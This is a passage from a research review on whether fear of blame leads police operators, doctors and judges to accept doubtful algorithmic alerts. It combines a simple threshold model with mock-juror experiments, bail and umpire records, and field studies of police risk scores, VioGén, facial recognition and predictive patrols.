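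False alarms can also make an operator reject more alerts without raising her threshold, because they lower her estimate of p. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assumes in its simulations that judges respond less to recommendations when these are less accurate, but it does not show that real judges do. An operator with a threshold of 7% who believes that 7.5% of alerts are right, and knows nothing else about them, will accept them all. If a run of false alarms lowers her estimate to 6%, she will reject them all.

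### An operator who cares about the people affected

Most police staff presumably care about more than their own careers. Suppose the operator also minds the harm itself, whether or not anyone finds out, and gives it a weight of w. A becomes 0.2 + w and R becomes 2.7 + 3w. Her threshold rises from 7% to 17% if w is 1, and to 21% if w is 3. As w increases further, the threshold approaches 25% but never exceeds it.

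That is true only if she weighs the two harms as the public does. If she cares only about people whom police visit without cause, a weight of 1 raises her threshold to 31%. If she cares only about victims, the same weight lowers it to 3%, so she accepts alerts that are more doubtful than those she would accept out of fear of blame alone.

A government might try to protect people from needless visits by increasing the penalty for wrong acceptances. In the basic formula, a higher A always raises the threshold, but the software's maker may also respond to the penalty. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) compares an altruistic doctor with one who responds to payment and legal liability. For one group of patients, the second doctor uses AI too often when liability is low and too rarely when it is moderate. When liability is high, the software company supplies a version that is equally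 accurate for different groups. This reduces the doctor's legal risk, so payment again leads her to use AI too often.

Fear of blame can also improve the decisions of an operator who cares too little about victims. Suppose the operator who does not regard violence between former partners as police business thinks a wrong rejection is only half as bad as a wrong acceptance. Without fear of blame, her threshold would be 67%. Adding the worked example's values for blame to her own view of the harm, with A = 1 + 0.2 and R = 0.5 + 2.7, lowers it to 27%, close to what the public wants. McLaughlin and Spiess likewise accept that a penalty for overruling the software may improve decisions if the human and the designer disagree about how bad the ordinary mistakes are.

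## What do experiments and court records show about blame and deference?

Fear of blame can lower an operator's acceptance threshold only if observers blame people more for overruling a machine that was right than for following one that was wrong. Decision-makers must also expect this blame and defer more because of it. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately, on doctors, judges and sports officials. Much of their work on AI predates today's systems, so an effect they measured in 2020 may be larger or smaller now.

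### Judging a decision by its result

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much more likely an event seems to people who know it happened. He asked small groups of students to read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and to estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. On average, students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read an otherwise identical account saying the British had won gave it 57%. Groups given a different outcome also rated that outcome as more likely. The effect remained when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

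The increase from 34% to 57% multiplies the odds by about 2.6. Suppose a critic thinks operators should accept any alert with at least a 25% chance of being right, and hindsight multiplies his odds by the same factor. After a killing, an alert that had an 11% chance of being right will seem to him to have had a 25% chance. He will condemn operators who rejected alerts with chances between those two figures, although by his own standard they were right to do so. The factor for a crime alert could be quite different from that for a war in Nepal.

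Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly if it turned out badly, even when the observer knows exactly what the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students in five studies. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students thought less of his decision if the patient died, although they knew the odds. Students who were asked said they should ignore the result, but they still took it into account.

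Participants also thought less of a gambler's reasoning if the option he had turned down would have paid off. People tend to make the same comparison after an alert is wrongly rejected, because the crime makes them think that the visit would have been worthwhile, but they rarely make it after one is wrongly accepted.

The participants were students judging invented or distant events, with nothing at stake. Both biases would also increase the blame on an operator who wrongly accepted a machine's advice when the result was an obvious disaster, so they do not explain why overruling a machine would attract extra blame.

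### Mock jurors and doctors who overrule AI

Better evidence on that question comes from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited 2,000 American adults to act as jurors and told them about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. She was harmed in every version, so the advice was wrong whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever the doctor rejected it.

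Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with American adults in 2023 and reported the results in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). The table gives the average ratings from both American samples, on a scale from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable).

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
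|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| **Standard** | Larger | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| **Larger** | Larger | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| **Larger** | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The fairest comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose and did the same harm. In the 2020 study, overruling the AI lowered a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose she gave, while giving the unorthodox dose lowered it by 0.68. In the 2023 study, overruling the AI lowered the rating by 0.42 points. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with roughly 0.7 standard deviations in 2020.

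It is unclear why the penalty shrank. People may have changed their minds about AI, but the two studies also recruited different people and excluded about a third of them from the analysis in 2020 and nearly half in 2023. Even the doctors judged least reasonable in 2023 were on the reasonable side of the scale.

An operator's disciplinary panel may consist of professionals, who could judge differently from laypeople. Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in such cases. The physicians rated the larger, non-standard dose about three-quarters of a point less reasonable if the AI had advised against it. For the standard dose, the AI's advice made no clear difference. The physicians seem to have penalised overruling the AI mainly when it also departed from normal practice. By that logic, other officers would judge an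 operator most harshly for rejecting an alert if her force normally visits everyone the system flags.

Unlike those two experiments, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) included a doctor who worked without AI. About 1,300 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer.

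In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had detected it. The figures for the cancer case were 65%, 64% and 79%. Support for the patient was therefore 14 to 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist had ignored a correct warning than when the story did not mention AI, but it was not clearly lower when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist.

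Some participants also learned how often the AI's positive findings were false. In the brain-bleed case, this reduced support for the patient from 73% to 49%, which eliminated the penalty for overruling the AI. In the cancer case, support fell only from 79% to 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An operator may therefore be blamed less for a wrong rejection if she can show how many false alarms she receives.

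Jurors also seem to care whether a doctor formed his own opinion before seeing the AI's. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes another mock-juror study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In its scenario, an AI flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist missed it, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Nearly 75% of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in his duty if he read the scan once, after the AI's alert. That fell to 53% if he had also read it before seeing the alert, although he reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

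All these mock jurors read a short scenario alone. They did not hear rival experts or deliberate together, and no money depended on their ratings. The experiments also measured blame only after a patient had been harmed. Tobia and colleagues note that a doctor who wants to avoid liability must also consider how likely the harm is. In the model of the operator's incentives, the experiments provide evidence about R, how bad a wrong rejection would be for her. Her decision depends on pR, which multiplies R by the probability that the rejection is wrong. If she is nearly certain that an alert is mistaken, even the prospect of severe blame may not make her accept it.

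NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor, according to an article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning.

### From doctors to public officials

The results may not extend to criminal justice. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments about judges with three representative American samples. Overall, participants blamed a judge no more for a bad result if she had disagreed with an algorithm, and no less if she had agreed with it, contrary to the researchers' expectations. An algorithm's advice affected blame no more than advice from other sources. Some participants blamed a judge who agreed with the algorithm because they thought she had abdicated her responsibility.

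People may be more willing to trust a machine to read a medical scan than to make a decision about someone's liberty. A police alert resembles both cases. Like a medical system's output, it is a prediction from data, but accepting it can lead officers to intrude on a person who has done nothing wrong.

In real cases, critics sometimes use a risk assessment against an official. Albright gives an example from Milwaukee, where the district attorney's office asked for low bail for a man who then drove through a Christmas parade in Waukesha, Wisconsin, in 2021, killing six people. Critics called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. He said the prosecutor handling the case had not seen the assessment because nobody had uploaded it to the office's system. By his account, then, she had not rejected a warning, but critics still treated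 the assessment as evidence against the office.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier and colleagues, 2021), people judged someone who had delegated a task to either a machine or another person. When the task went badly, those who had delegated to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who had delegated to a person, but when it went well, the choice made no difference. However, delegating a whole task is different from accepting advice, because an operator who accepts an alert still makes the decision herself.

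*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that people generally blamed artificial agents about as much as they blamed humans or companies. But they blamed an artificial agent less when it caused harm than when luck prevented the harm, the reverse of ordinary outcome bias. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people are trying to avoid a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can properly answer. If so, people may look for a human to blame after a disaster, possibly the operator who accepted the alert.

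### Separating fear from trust

Some professionals say they worry about their legal position if they overrule a machine. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, 21 of 65 radiologists had this concern. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study of psychiatric medicine, had similar concerns. One described a tool that flags a patient as a suicide risk when the doctor's own conversation with the patient suggests otherwise. A police operator who doubts an alert is in a similar position. These concerns don't show that doctors defer to the tools, because a doctor can worry about a lawsuit and still follow her own judgment.

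People also follow bad advice when they don't fear blame. Adensamer and colleagues describe a 2008 laboratory study in which participants had to spot faulty recommendations from a system that had previously worked well. All of them checked the recommendations less carefully than they should have. To show that fear of blame matters, a researcher must change the consequences of mistakes without changing how much people trust the machine.

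Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied court records of 38,953 American bail hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. Software recommended whether to release or detain each defendant. Judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but returned to normal soon after. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little.

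Judges have no obvious reason to trust software more in the weeks before an election, so concern about voters is a better explanation than trust. But the study included only seventeen judges, and judges might be stricter with dangerous-looking defendants before an election even without software. The study therefore cannot distinguish a fear of overruling the software from a fear of releasing the wrong person.

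*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) came closer by varying what radiologists were told would stay on file. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. On three occasions, they also saw results that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of these results wrong, including eight false alarms. They told the radiologists that the AI's results would not be saved in one of these three sessions but would be kept in the other two.

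The radiologists agreed with fewer of the false alarms when they believed that the AI's results would not be saved. The AI was equally accurate in that session, so trust alone does not easily explain the difference. This is the most direct evidence here that saving a warning makes people accept advice they might otherwise reject. But it is very weak evidence, because it comes from six radiologists and eight false alarms, and the radiologists saw the same X-rays repeatedly.

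### A recommendation as cover

Albright studied bail cases in Kentucky, where judges could already hear whether software rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new state law also recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money. The law changed the advice judges received but not how the software calculated risk. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk" over the phone.

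Albright compared defendants covered by the recommendation with high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Her data include about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. After the change, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. Among defendants just below the cutoff for high risk, the recommendation increased the share released without money bail by 6.2 points, from a base of 16%.

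Part of the increase could have come from judges who had ignored the risk ratings, because the law also required judges to consider the ratings. Albright estimated that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases, and she allowed for this in her final estimate of a 30–40% increase for cases near the cutoff. She also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learned almost nothing new from these people's low ratings, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 points.

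This design separates a recommendation from the information behind it well, but Albright did not measure fear of blame. She suggests that a judge who released someone on the state's advice could blame the state if that person offended, and notes that judges in New York have publicly said the law forced them to release people. Judges in Kentucky might also have changed their decisions because they respected the legislature's wishes or found it easier not to give a reason. In another version of her abstract, Albright writes only that recommendations may change the negative consequences of certain decisions, and does not mention liability.

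Protection from blame could encourage either risk-taking or caution, because it applies to whoever follows the recommendation. In Kentucky it encouraged judges to take a risk, whereas most police alerts encourage operators to be cautious.

Albright also reports a study by Hausman (2024) of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose staff decide whether to hold people they have arrested. After the agency's software stopped recommending release, the release rate fell by 50%. These staff are much more like police officers than judges are. But the agency changed the software's risk predictions at the same time, so Hausman could not isolate the effect of losing the recommendation.

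People do not always follow such advice. In the records that Angelova and colleagues analysed, judges released 67% of the defendants whom the software recommended detaining. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia reported that risk tools had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed them. The finding on incarceration is compatible with Albright's result, because a change in the first bail decision need not change the number of people in jail to a similar degree.

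Professionals often do not consult their software. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites a review of clinical decision support which found that doctors and other staff used it in an average of only 34.2% of the cases where they could have. If police are similar, officers may rarely accept doubtful alerts to avoid blame because they seldom look at the alerts.

### Umpires after a public correction

Almog and colleagues found in records of 698 men's tennis matches that officials shifted towards calling close balls in. The officials made their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so the shift cannot come from following its advice. Tennis therefore lets researchers study fear of error without advice from a machine.

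Almog and colleagues also found that public corrections changed officials' later calls in the same match. Officials became less likely to call close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "in" call, and more likely to do so after it overturned an "out" call. The shift was larger after a mistaken "out" call, by about 9 percentage points for each correction, which fits the idea that officials particularly wanted to avoid arguments over whether to replay a point.

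To check whether officials were simply paying more attention after any challenge, the researchers compared what happened after overturned and confirmed calls. After an overturned "out" call, officials moved 11.5 points further towards calling balls in than after a confirmed one. Being wrong in public therefore seems to have affected their calls, beyond the effect of being reviewed. But the study cannot separate embarrassment from what officials may have learned about their own eyesight, and players chose when to challenge.

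An operator might react similarly if an alert she rejected came true in front of her colleagues. She could start accepting more alerts because the experience frightened her, or because she had good reason to think she had been underestimating the risk.

Being watched can also discourage people from relying on AI. Almog and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people disregarded AI advice out of concern for their image, although no money depended on what others thought of them. In another experiment, workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. An operator whose team despises the software may reject a good alert to avoid looking as if she needs a computer to do her job.

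### When accountability reduces deference

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that accountability reduced automation bias. This is evidence against the idea that fear of having to explain a decision makes people rely too much on machines. Students operated a simplified flight simulator with a computer aid that monitored the instruments. The aid sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction, but the students could always check the instruments, which were reliable.

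Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who did not expect to explain themselves. Holding students to account for narrower goals, such as responding quickly, did not have the same benefit.

This result contradicts the simple claim that more accountability makes people accept more doubtful advice. The students had to justify their accuracy, so following a wrong instruction would count against them just as ignoring a right one would. They could also use the instruments to find out whether an instruction was right. In signal detection terms, accountability probably improved their sensitivity by making them check. A police operator whose superiors ask only about wrong rejections has a reason to lower her threshold for accepting alerts, and checking may not help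 her much if the file contains nothing that confirms or refutes the forecast.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews many experiments on how people think when they have to answer to others. People tend to think harder if they know in advance that they will answer to a well-informed audience, if they do not know what that audience wants to hear, and if it cares about accuracy and about how they reach their decisions. If they do know what the audience wants, they often just conform. An operator who believes her inspector wants every alert answered can please him by sending a car without thinking about the alert.

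The student result is also limited because the simulator was a game with no passengers, and students may be easier to influence than experienced staff. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in *Automation Bias* and found that telling them they would have to account for their performance made no difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

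A better test for policing would give operators the same alerts and randomly assign each operator to explain only their wrong rejections, only their wrong acceptances, or both. Before deciding on each alert, operators would estimate how likely it was to be right. If those who had to explain only wrong rejections accepted more alerts than the others at the same estimated probability, fear of blame would be the natural explanation. If those who had to explain both errors became better at telling right alerts from wrong ones, Skitka and colleagues' result would extend to police work.

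### What carries over to policing

Hindsight and outcome bias probably carry over best to predictive policing, because they do not depend on medicine or machines, and a killing gives people an especially strong reason to think that somebody should have foreseen it. The mock-juror experiments are a less certain guide. A brain bleed is already visible on the scan when a radiologist misses it, so jurors may reasonably think that a second look would have revealed it. An operator who rejects a forecast of violence could check the file repeatedly and find nothing, because the violence has not happened yet.

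The two errors are also easier to compare in the medical experiments than in police work. In Tobia and colleagues' scenario, the same patient suffers whether the doctor wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects the AI's advice. In policing, a wrong rejection can do far more visible harm than a wrong acceptance, so an operator could be blamed much more for it even if nobody cared that she had overruled a machine.

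The bail and radiology studies make it plausible that police staff would respond to blame, but not that they would respond to the same degree. Judges who face voters are unusual. American sheriffs face them too, but a British constable does not, and his name may never become public. A bail judge also has to decide what to do with the defendant in front of her, whereas an officer who dreads having to justify a rejection can avoid the decision by leaving the alert unopened.

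## What do police officers do with alerts they doubt?

The most direct evidence that police staff fear blame for ignoring risk scores comes from one mid-sized English force. For *Algorithmic policing* (2022), Marciniak interviewed seven of its officers in 2018 about software that scores every suspect and convicted offender in the force's database. A chief inspector worried that, after an incident, the software would turn out to have held a warning: "someone turns around and says, 'It was there. Why didn't you do it?'" Several of the other officers saw the same danger.

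In the chief inspector's scenario, nobody had opened the alert or noticed the score, so nobody had wrongly rejected it. An officer who fears this has a strong reason to look at every high score, but not necessarily to act on it. The chief inspector treated looking as a defence. If a score had risen only because of old offences, the team could set it aside and say that "at least we looked at it and made that decision".

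In the force's tasking meetings, which decide whom to deal with, officers must justify their choices to their colleagues against the scores, especially if they want to ignore a score. Marciniak describes no written log of these decisions, so an officer who had to defend one a year later might have little evidence to support it.

### Checking a score and setting it aside

The software, which Marciniak calls DataVis, multiplies two numbers. One is a person's estimated risk of reoffending, based on the timing, number and type of their offences in the previous two years. The other is the total harm of the crimes on their record, with 100 points for a murder and 40 for a burglary. If the first number is a percentage, a man with one murder on his record and a 10% risk of reoffending scores the same as a man with five burglaries and a 5% risk. An officer who sets aside a high score may therefore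 agree with the software about the risk but think the harm happened too long ago to matter.

Officers can open the case files behind a score, and sometimes they find a mistake. Police arrested one woman and more than 20 other people in a murder inquiry. They did not charge the woman, but her score still rose, and she appeared on the force's most-wanted list. The chief inspector's team read the file and took her off the list. Marciniak writes that the score counts only offences that led to a conviction or are still awaiting a court's decision, so an arrest without a charge should not have raised it.

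Her case was easy to defend because the officers could point to a specific error. The same chief inspector described a case in which checking the file had the opposite effect. A neighbour reported a domestic incident, and the officers who attended treated it as a quarrel between two brothers. A colleague then noticed a very high score and asked why it was so high. The records suggested that one brother might well stab the other, and the force put much stricter safeguards in place. The officers changed their minds because of what they read rather than out of fear of overruling the software.

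Most high scores received no such attention. Work with one offender takes three to six months, and new names appear at the top of the list every week or two. The chief inspector said there was no policy for choosing which people to work with, so the team went by instinct and tried to manage "maybe the top one or two". A neighbourhood sergeant also kept working on street drug use and minor disorder, which mattered to residents but hardly affected the scores. Fear of blame probably did not control these officers' decisions, since they left so many high scores alone.

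Seven interviews can show that the fear exists, but not how common it is or whether it changes decisions. None of the officers Marciniak quotes describes acting on a score they believed was wrong, but this is weak evidence that nobody does. If one in ten users did, a random sample of seven would include none of them almost half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 48%), and an officer who did might not admit it in an interview.

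The sample was not random either. The force's business intelligence manager, one of the seven, introduced Marciniak to "power users", who had given the developers feedback or ranked high in the software's usage records. They probably trusted the scores more than their colleagues did. That makes their removal of a name from the list more significant, but we can learn little from them about officers who never open the software.

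### Spain's 95%

Spanish police seem to disagree far less often with VioGén, which sets a woman's risk level by weighting an officer's answers to a standard form about partner violence. Under the rules in force in the 2016 Seville case, officers could raise that level but not lower it.

Officers leave the risk level assigned by VioGén unchanged about 95% of the time. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, gave this figure in its 2022 external audit of the system, and the *New York Times* reported the same figure in 2024, attributing it to officials. Eticas had no access to the system's internal data, so both sources probably got the figure from the Spanish authorities.

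A rule that forbids officers to lower the level the software assigns can by itself produce a high rate of apparent agreement, so the 95% figure does not mean that officers agree with the software that often. Suppose that officers assess 1,000 cases and think the level is right in 800, too high in 150 and too low in 50. If they raise the 50 but may not lower the 150, they leave 950 levels unchanged, although they disagreed with 200.

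An officer can also influence the risk level before the software calculates it. Marciniak cites research on offender managers in Britain and Canada who chose their answers to assessment questions so that the score would match their own judgement. Spanish officers fill in the VioGén form themselves and could do the same. Some of the 95% may then be cases in which the officer chose answers to produce the level they already thought was right.

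Fear of a wrong rejection does not explain the figure very well. An officer who feared that a woman might be killed after he underestimated the danger would often raise her level, since nobody is likely to blame him for giving her too much protection, but officers rarely do this. They may trust the software or have no time to reconsider its result. They may also think a low level protects them from blame, much as Kentucky's judges may have thought about the state's advice to release defendants. An officer can say that the software set the low level if he leaves it alone, but raising it commits colleagues to extra work because of his own opinion.

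In January 2025, the Spanish government introduced VioGén 2, which abolished the lowest risk level, *no apreciado* ("not detected"). Every woman in the system is now rated at least low risk. This should protect some women whom officers would otherwise have left at *no apreciado*. It also makes override rates from before and after 2025 hard to compare, because officers can no longer raise a rating from that level.

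### Live matches in London

Police using live facial recognition have only moments to decide whether to trust an alert. Cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people police want to find, and an operator must judge whether each match is credible before officers stop anyone. The choice between accepting and rejecting an alert is similar in predictive policing, although facial recognition identifies people rather than forecasting crimes.

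Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London police's trials of live facial recognition and published an independent report in 2019. They analysed 42 matches, of which operators rejected 16 and accepted 26. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The match was wrong for 14 of the people stopped and right for eight. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat matches as credible even though they were supposed to assess them.

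The operators rejected 38% of the software's matches, so they were not simply obeying it. But nearly two-thirds of the people officers stopped were not the people on the watchlist, which suggests that the operators had a low threshold for accepting a match.

Even an operator who did not fear blame may have had good reason to accept doubtful matches. If she rejects a match, the person walks away and police may lose a suspect. If she accepts it, an officer can usually settle the question by asking for identification. The stop still takes up an innocent person's time and may humiliate them, and an operator in a control room may give that too little weight. We cannot tell from Fussey and Murray's figures whether she accepted doubtful matches because she trusted the software, wanted to catch suspects or was afraid to let one go.

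### Patrols that officers think are pointless

Officers are much more critical of software that directs their patrols. For *The ‘uberization of policing’?* (2020), Sandhu and Fussey interviewed 40 members of four British police organisations in 2017 and 2019, including front-line officers, analysts and people developing the software. Many thought they learned nothing new from the forecasts. The head of one digital policing unit said of a forecast of thefts from shops, "Well, no shit!" Others worried that biased records would produce biased forecasts or, as one put it, that "hotspots get hotter" when officers keep visiting them.

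The most sceptical officers said they would switch the software off, or leave it on and rarely follow it. Their managers had expected this. A chief inspector and a software developer proposed giving officers one point for reaching a forecast area and another for completing a task there, and publishing the scores. In the model of the operator's incentives, losing these points would be a small penalty for every rejection, whether or not the officer was right to reject the alert. Some officers already planned to get round the scheme by only appearing to comply.

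The officers were saying what they intended to do, and one who tells a researcher that he will ignore a computer might still follow it on a quiet night. Sandhu and Fussey found their interviewees through senior contacts and then through referrals from other interviewees, so the 40 are not a representative sample of British police. Even so, these officers spoke of ignoring forecasts without any apparent fear that a crime would follow and a superior would ask why they had done so.

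Some officers expected trouble if they did follow the software. The head of another digital unit said that, as the senior officer investigating a serious offence, they "would be really unhappy" to pursue a lead that came only from a computer. An officer who works for someone like that has to explain why they accepted an alert rather than why they rejected it.

Researchers in Philadelphia watched officers at work instead of asking about their plans. From June 2015 to January 2016, the city's police tested software that marked three 500-foot squares in each district for every eight-hour shift. In some districts, commanders assigned a car to the squares and excused its officers from most radio calls elsewhere. *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer’s craft*, by Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, draws on just over 100 shifts that researchers spent in these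 cars.

Many of the officers thought the exercise was foolish. One said that "no computer algorithm can interpret real life". Two others complained that the software had missed a killing by one block and had not moved its patrol square afterwards, although in their experience one shooting often leads to another nearby. An officer with ten calls waiting said sarcastically, "So I'm really gonna patrol that grid area".

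Yet officers often did patrol squares they considered pointless. The same two officers who complained about the missed killing drove slowly through a quiet square one December night, although it made no sense to them as a target, and told some children playing in the street to go home. They followed the alert only because patrolling the squares was their assignment. A researcher who looked only at the car's movements might have wrongly concluded that they trusted the alert or feared blame.

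Philadelphia's officers worried about blame from other officers. They felt they should take their share of calls and come quickly when a colleague was in danger, and some grew angrier with each call they could not answer. Leaving other work undone was therefore bad for them, which raises the model's acceptance threshold. But wrongly rejecting an alert was unlikely to harm them. Crimes in such small areas are so rare that Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no case in which officers had caught the predicted crime in progress.

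Some officers came to like the assignment. One had worked in her district for years and was surprised to find streets she had never patrolled. Others said they had more time to talk to residents and pick up information. An officer may therefore accept a forecast because she wants to be on that street, even if she thinks a burglary there is unlikely.

### Analysts who rewrite the forecast

In the Netherlands, a forecast may change before it reaches a patrol. The Dutch police introduced their Crime Anticipation System in 2013. It divides the map into 125-metre squares and the day into four-hour blocks, then estimates the chance of crime in each. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes how the system worked in one large city, based on 410 hours of observation and 18 formal interviews.

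The system's main developer did not expect patrol officers to study its output. He called them "very eager to act and not very eager to think". The police therefore assigned staff called intelligence officers to explain the forecasts. Many had previously collected records for investigators and had little influence. Once they were interpreting the software, they began to steer what patrols did, relying heavily on their own judgement.

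Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, gives these intermediaries the roles of messenger, interpreter and curator. *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, by Beer, Mindlin and colleagues, summarises this research and reports that the intermediaries eventually replaced the software's predictions with their own. According to Marciniak, they did so because police managers wanted to know why a patrol should go to a particular area, and the software could not provide an explanation.

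Accountability led these analysts to reject alerts, because they had to explain to their superiors why they were sending officers somewhere, and "the computer chose it" was not a good enough answer. Officers in the English force also had to justify themselves to their superiors, but they had to explain why they were ignoring a score, so following it was easier to defend.

The Dutch patrol officers knew little about any of this. Waardenburg and colleagues found that the officers increasingly believed the algorithm was objective, although the advice they received depended largely on the opinions of others in the police. An officer who followed it might sincerely say she had trusted the computer. If she skipped a recommended street and a burglary followed, an investigator would first have to find out whether the software or an analyst had chosen that street.

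Police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia also put analysts between the software and the patrols. Every week, a central team sends out forecasts of residential burglary. Analysts in each region evaluate the forecasts and pass them on. Patrol officers are then expected to spend more time in the areas at risk. In early 2025, Beer and colleagues observed four of these analysts and then let them try a program that answered questions about the forecasts.

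The analysts liked seeing information they had previously lacked, but found much of it too scientific. One wanted an explanation such as that people in a certain area have little money, cannot afford expensive watches and so do not attract burglars. An analyst can compare a reason like that with what she knows about the area. If she has only a list of statistics she does not understand, she will find it hard to explain why she rejected the forecast.

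Beer and colleagues noticed that the program revealed how uncertain the forecasts were, though they did not count how many the analysts rejected. Normally each unit passes on only its decision and not its doubts, so the next unit can act as though the matter were settled. An analyst who has seen the doubts can no longer claim she didn't know about them, and she might have to answer for a wasted patrol as well as for a burglary.

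### Advice that confirms what officers already think

Two Dutch experiments directly tested what happens when software's advice contradicts an officer's judgment. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 serving street officers up to three realistic scenarios each, yielding 294 decisions. In each scenario, a mock AI system recommended where to close off the area around a crime. The advice either matched or contradicted the officers' professional intuition, and came with or without an explanation.

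Officers trusted and followed the advice more when it matched what they already thought. Explanations made no difference to their trust. Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers are prone to confirmation bias (favouring information that supports their existing view) but not to automation bias. This suggests that a fair algorithm may not correct an officer's prejudices, but also that officers are unlikely to accept many alerts they doubt.

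However, the experiment left out the consequences that could make officers afraid to reject an alert. Nobody could be hurt, no inquiry would follow, and the researchers did not vary whether officers would have to explain their choices. The experiment therefore shows how officers treat unwelcome advice when they can safely reject it.

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, came slightly closer to real accountability. They recruited 12 retired Dutch officers, most of whom had held senior posts. In each of eight rounds, an officer read investigation notes, chose an area for a patrol, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. The researchers said that the chief of an intelligence unit would review these decisions. Officers gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one.

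The retired officers mostly used the AI to confirm their own judgement, and half of them said they had reasoned for themselves before looking at its recommendation. On average, they chose the right area in four of the eight rounds. The researchers had set the answers beforehand so that the AI was right in four rounds and the officers' notes in five. Officers would therefore have done just as well by always following the AI, and slightly better by always following their notes. Explanations did not help them tell good advice from bad, although a combination of text and pictures made them say they trusted the AI more.

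The study cannot show whether accountability matters, because all 12 officers expected the imaginary review. The review also penalised every wrong choice equally, whether the officer had followed the AI or overruled it, so officers had no reason to choose defensively. They were retired, so they had no careers to lose. Mehrotra and colleagues recruited them partly because serving officers were reluctant to take part during the debate over the EU's new AI law.

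The same researchers gave the task to 180 members of the public, and 12 said they just followed the AI when its explanation was too hard to understand. One wondered how a police officer could judge an area under military control, and concluded, "go with AI!" People can evidently accept advice without assessing it, just to save effort.

### Why do officers fear some alerts and ignore others?

Staff seem to worry most about alerts that concern people, and to resist those that concern places.

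| Police setting | What the alert identifies | Gravest crime at issue | How staff responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English force's risk scores** | A likely offender | Killing | Feared missing a high score, but removed a name and left most others alone |
| **VioGén in Spain** | A woman in danger | Killing | Left about 95% of levels unchanged |
| **Facial recognition in London** | A wanted person | Depends on the watchlist | Accepted 26 of 42 matches |
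| **Patrol squares in Philadelphia** | A few streets | Theft and burglary, later shootings and killings | Patrolled under orders, often with resentment |
| **Crime forecasts in the Netherlands** | A square on a map | Mainly burglary | Analysts came to use their own predictions |

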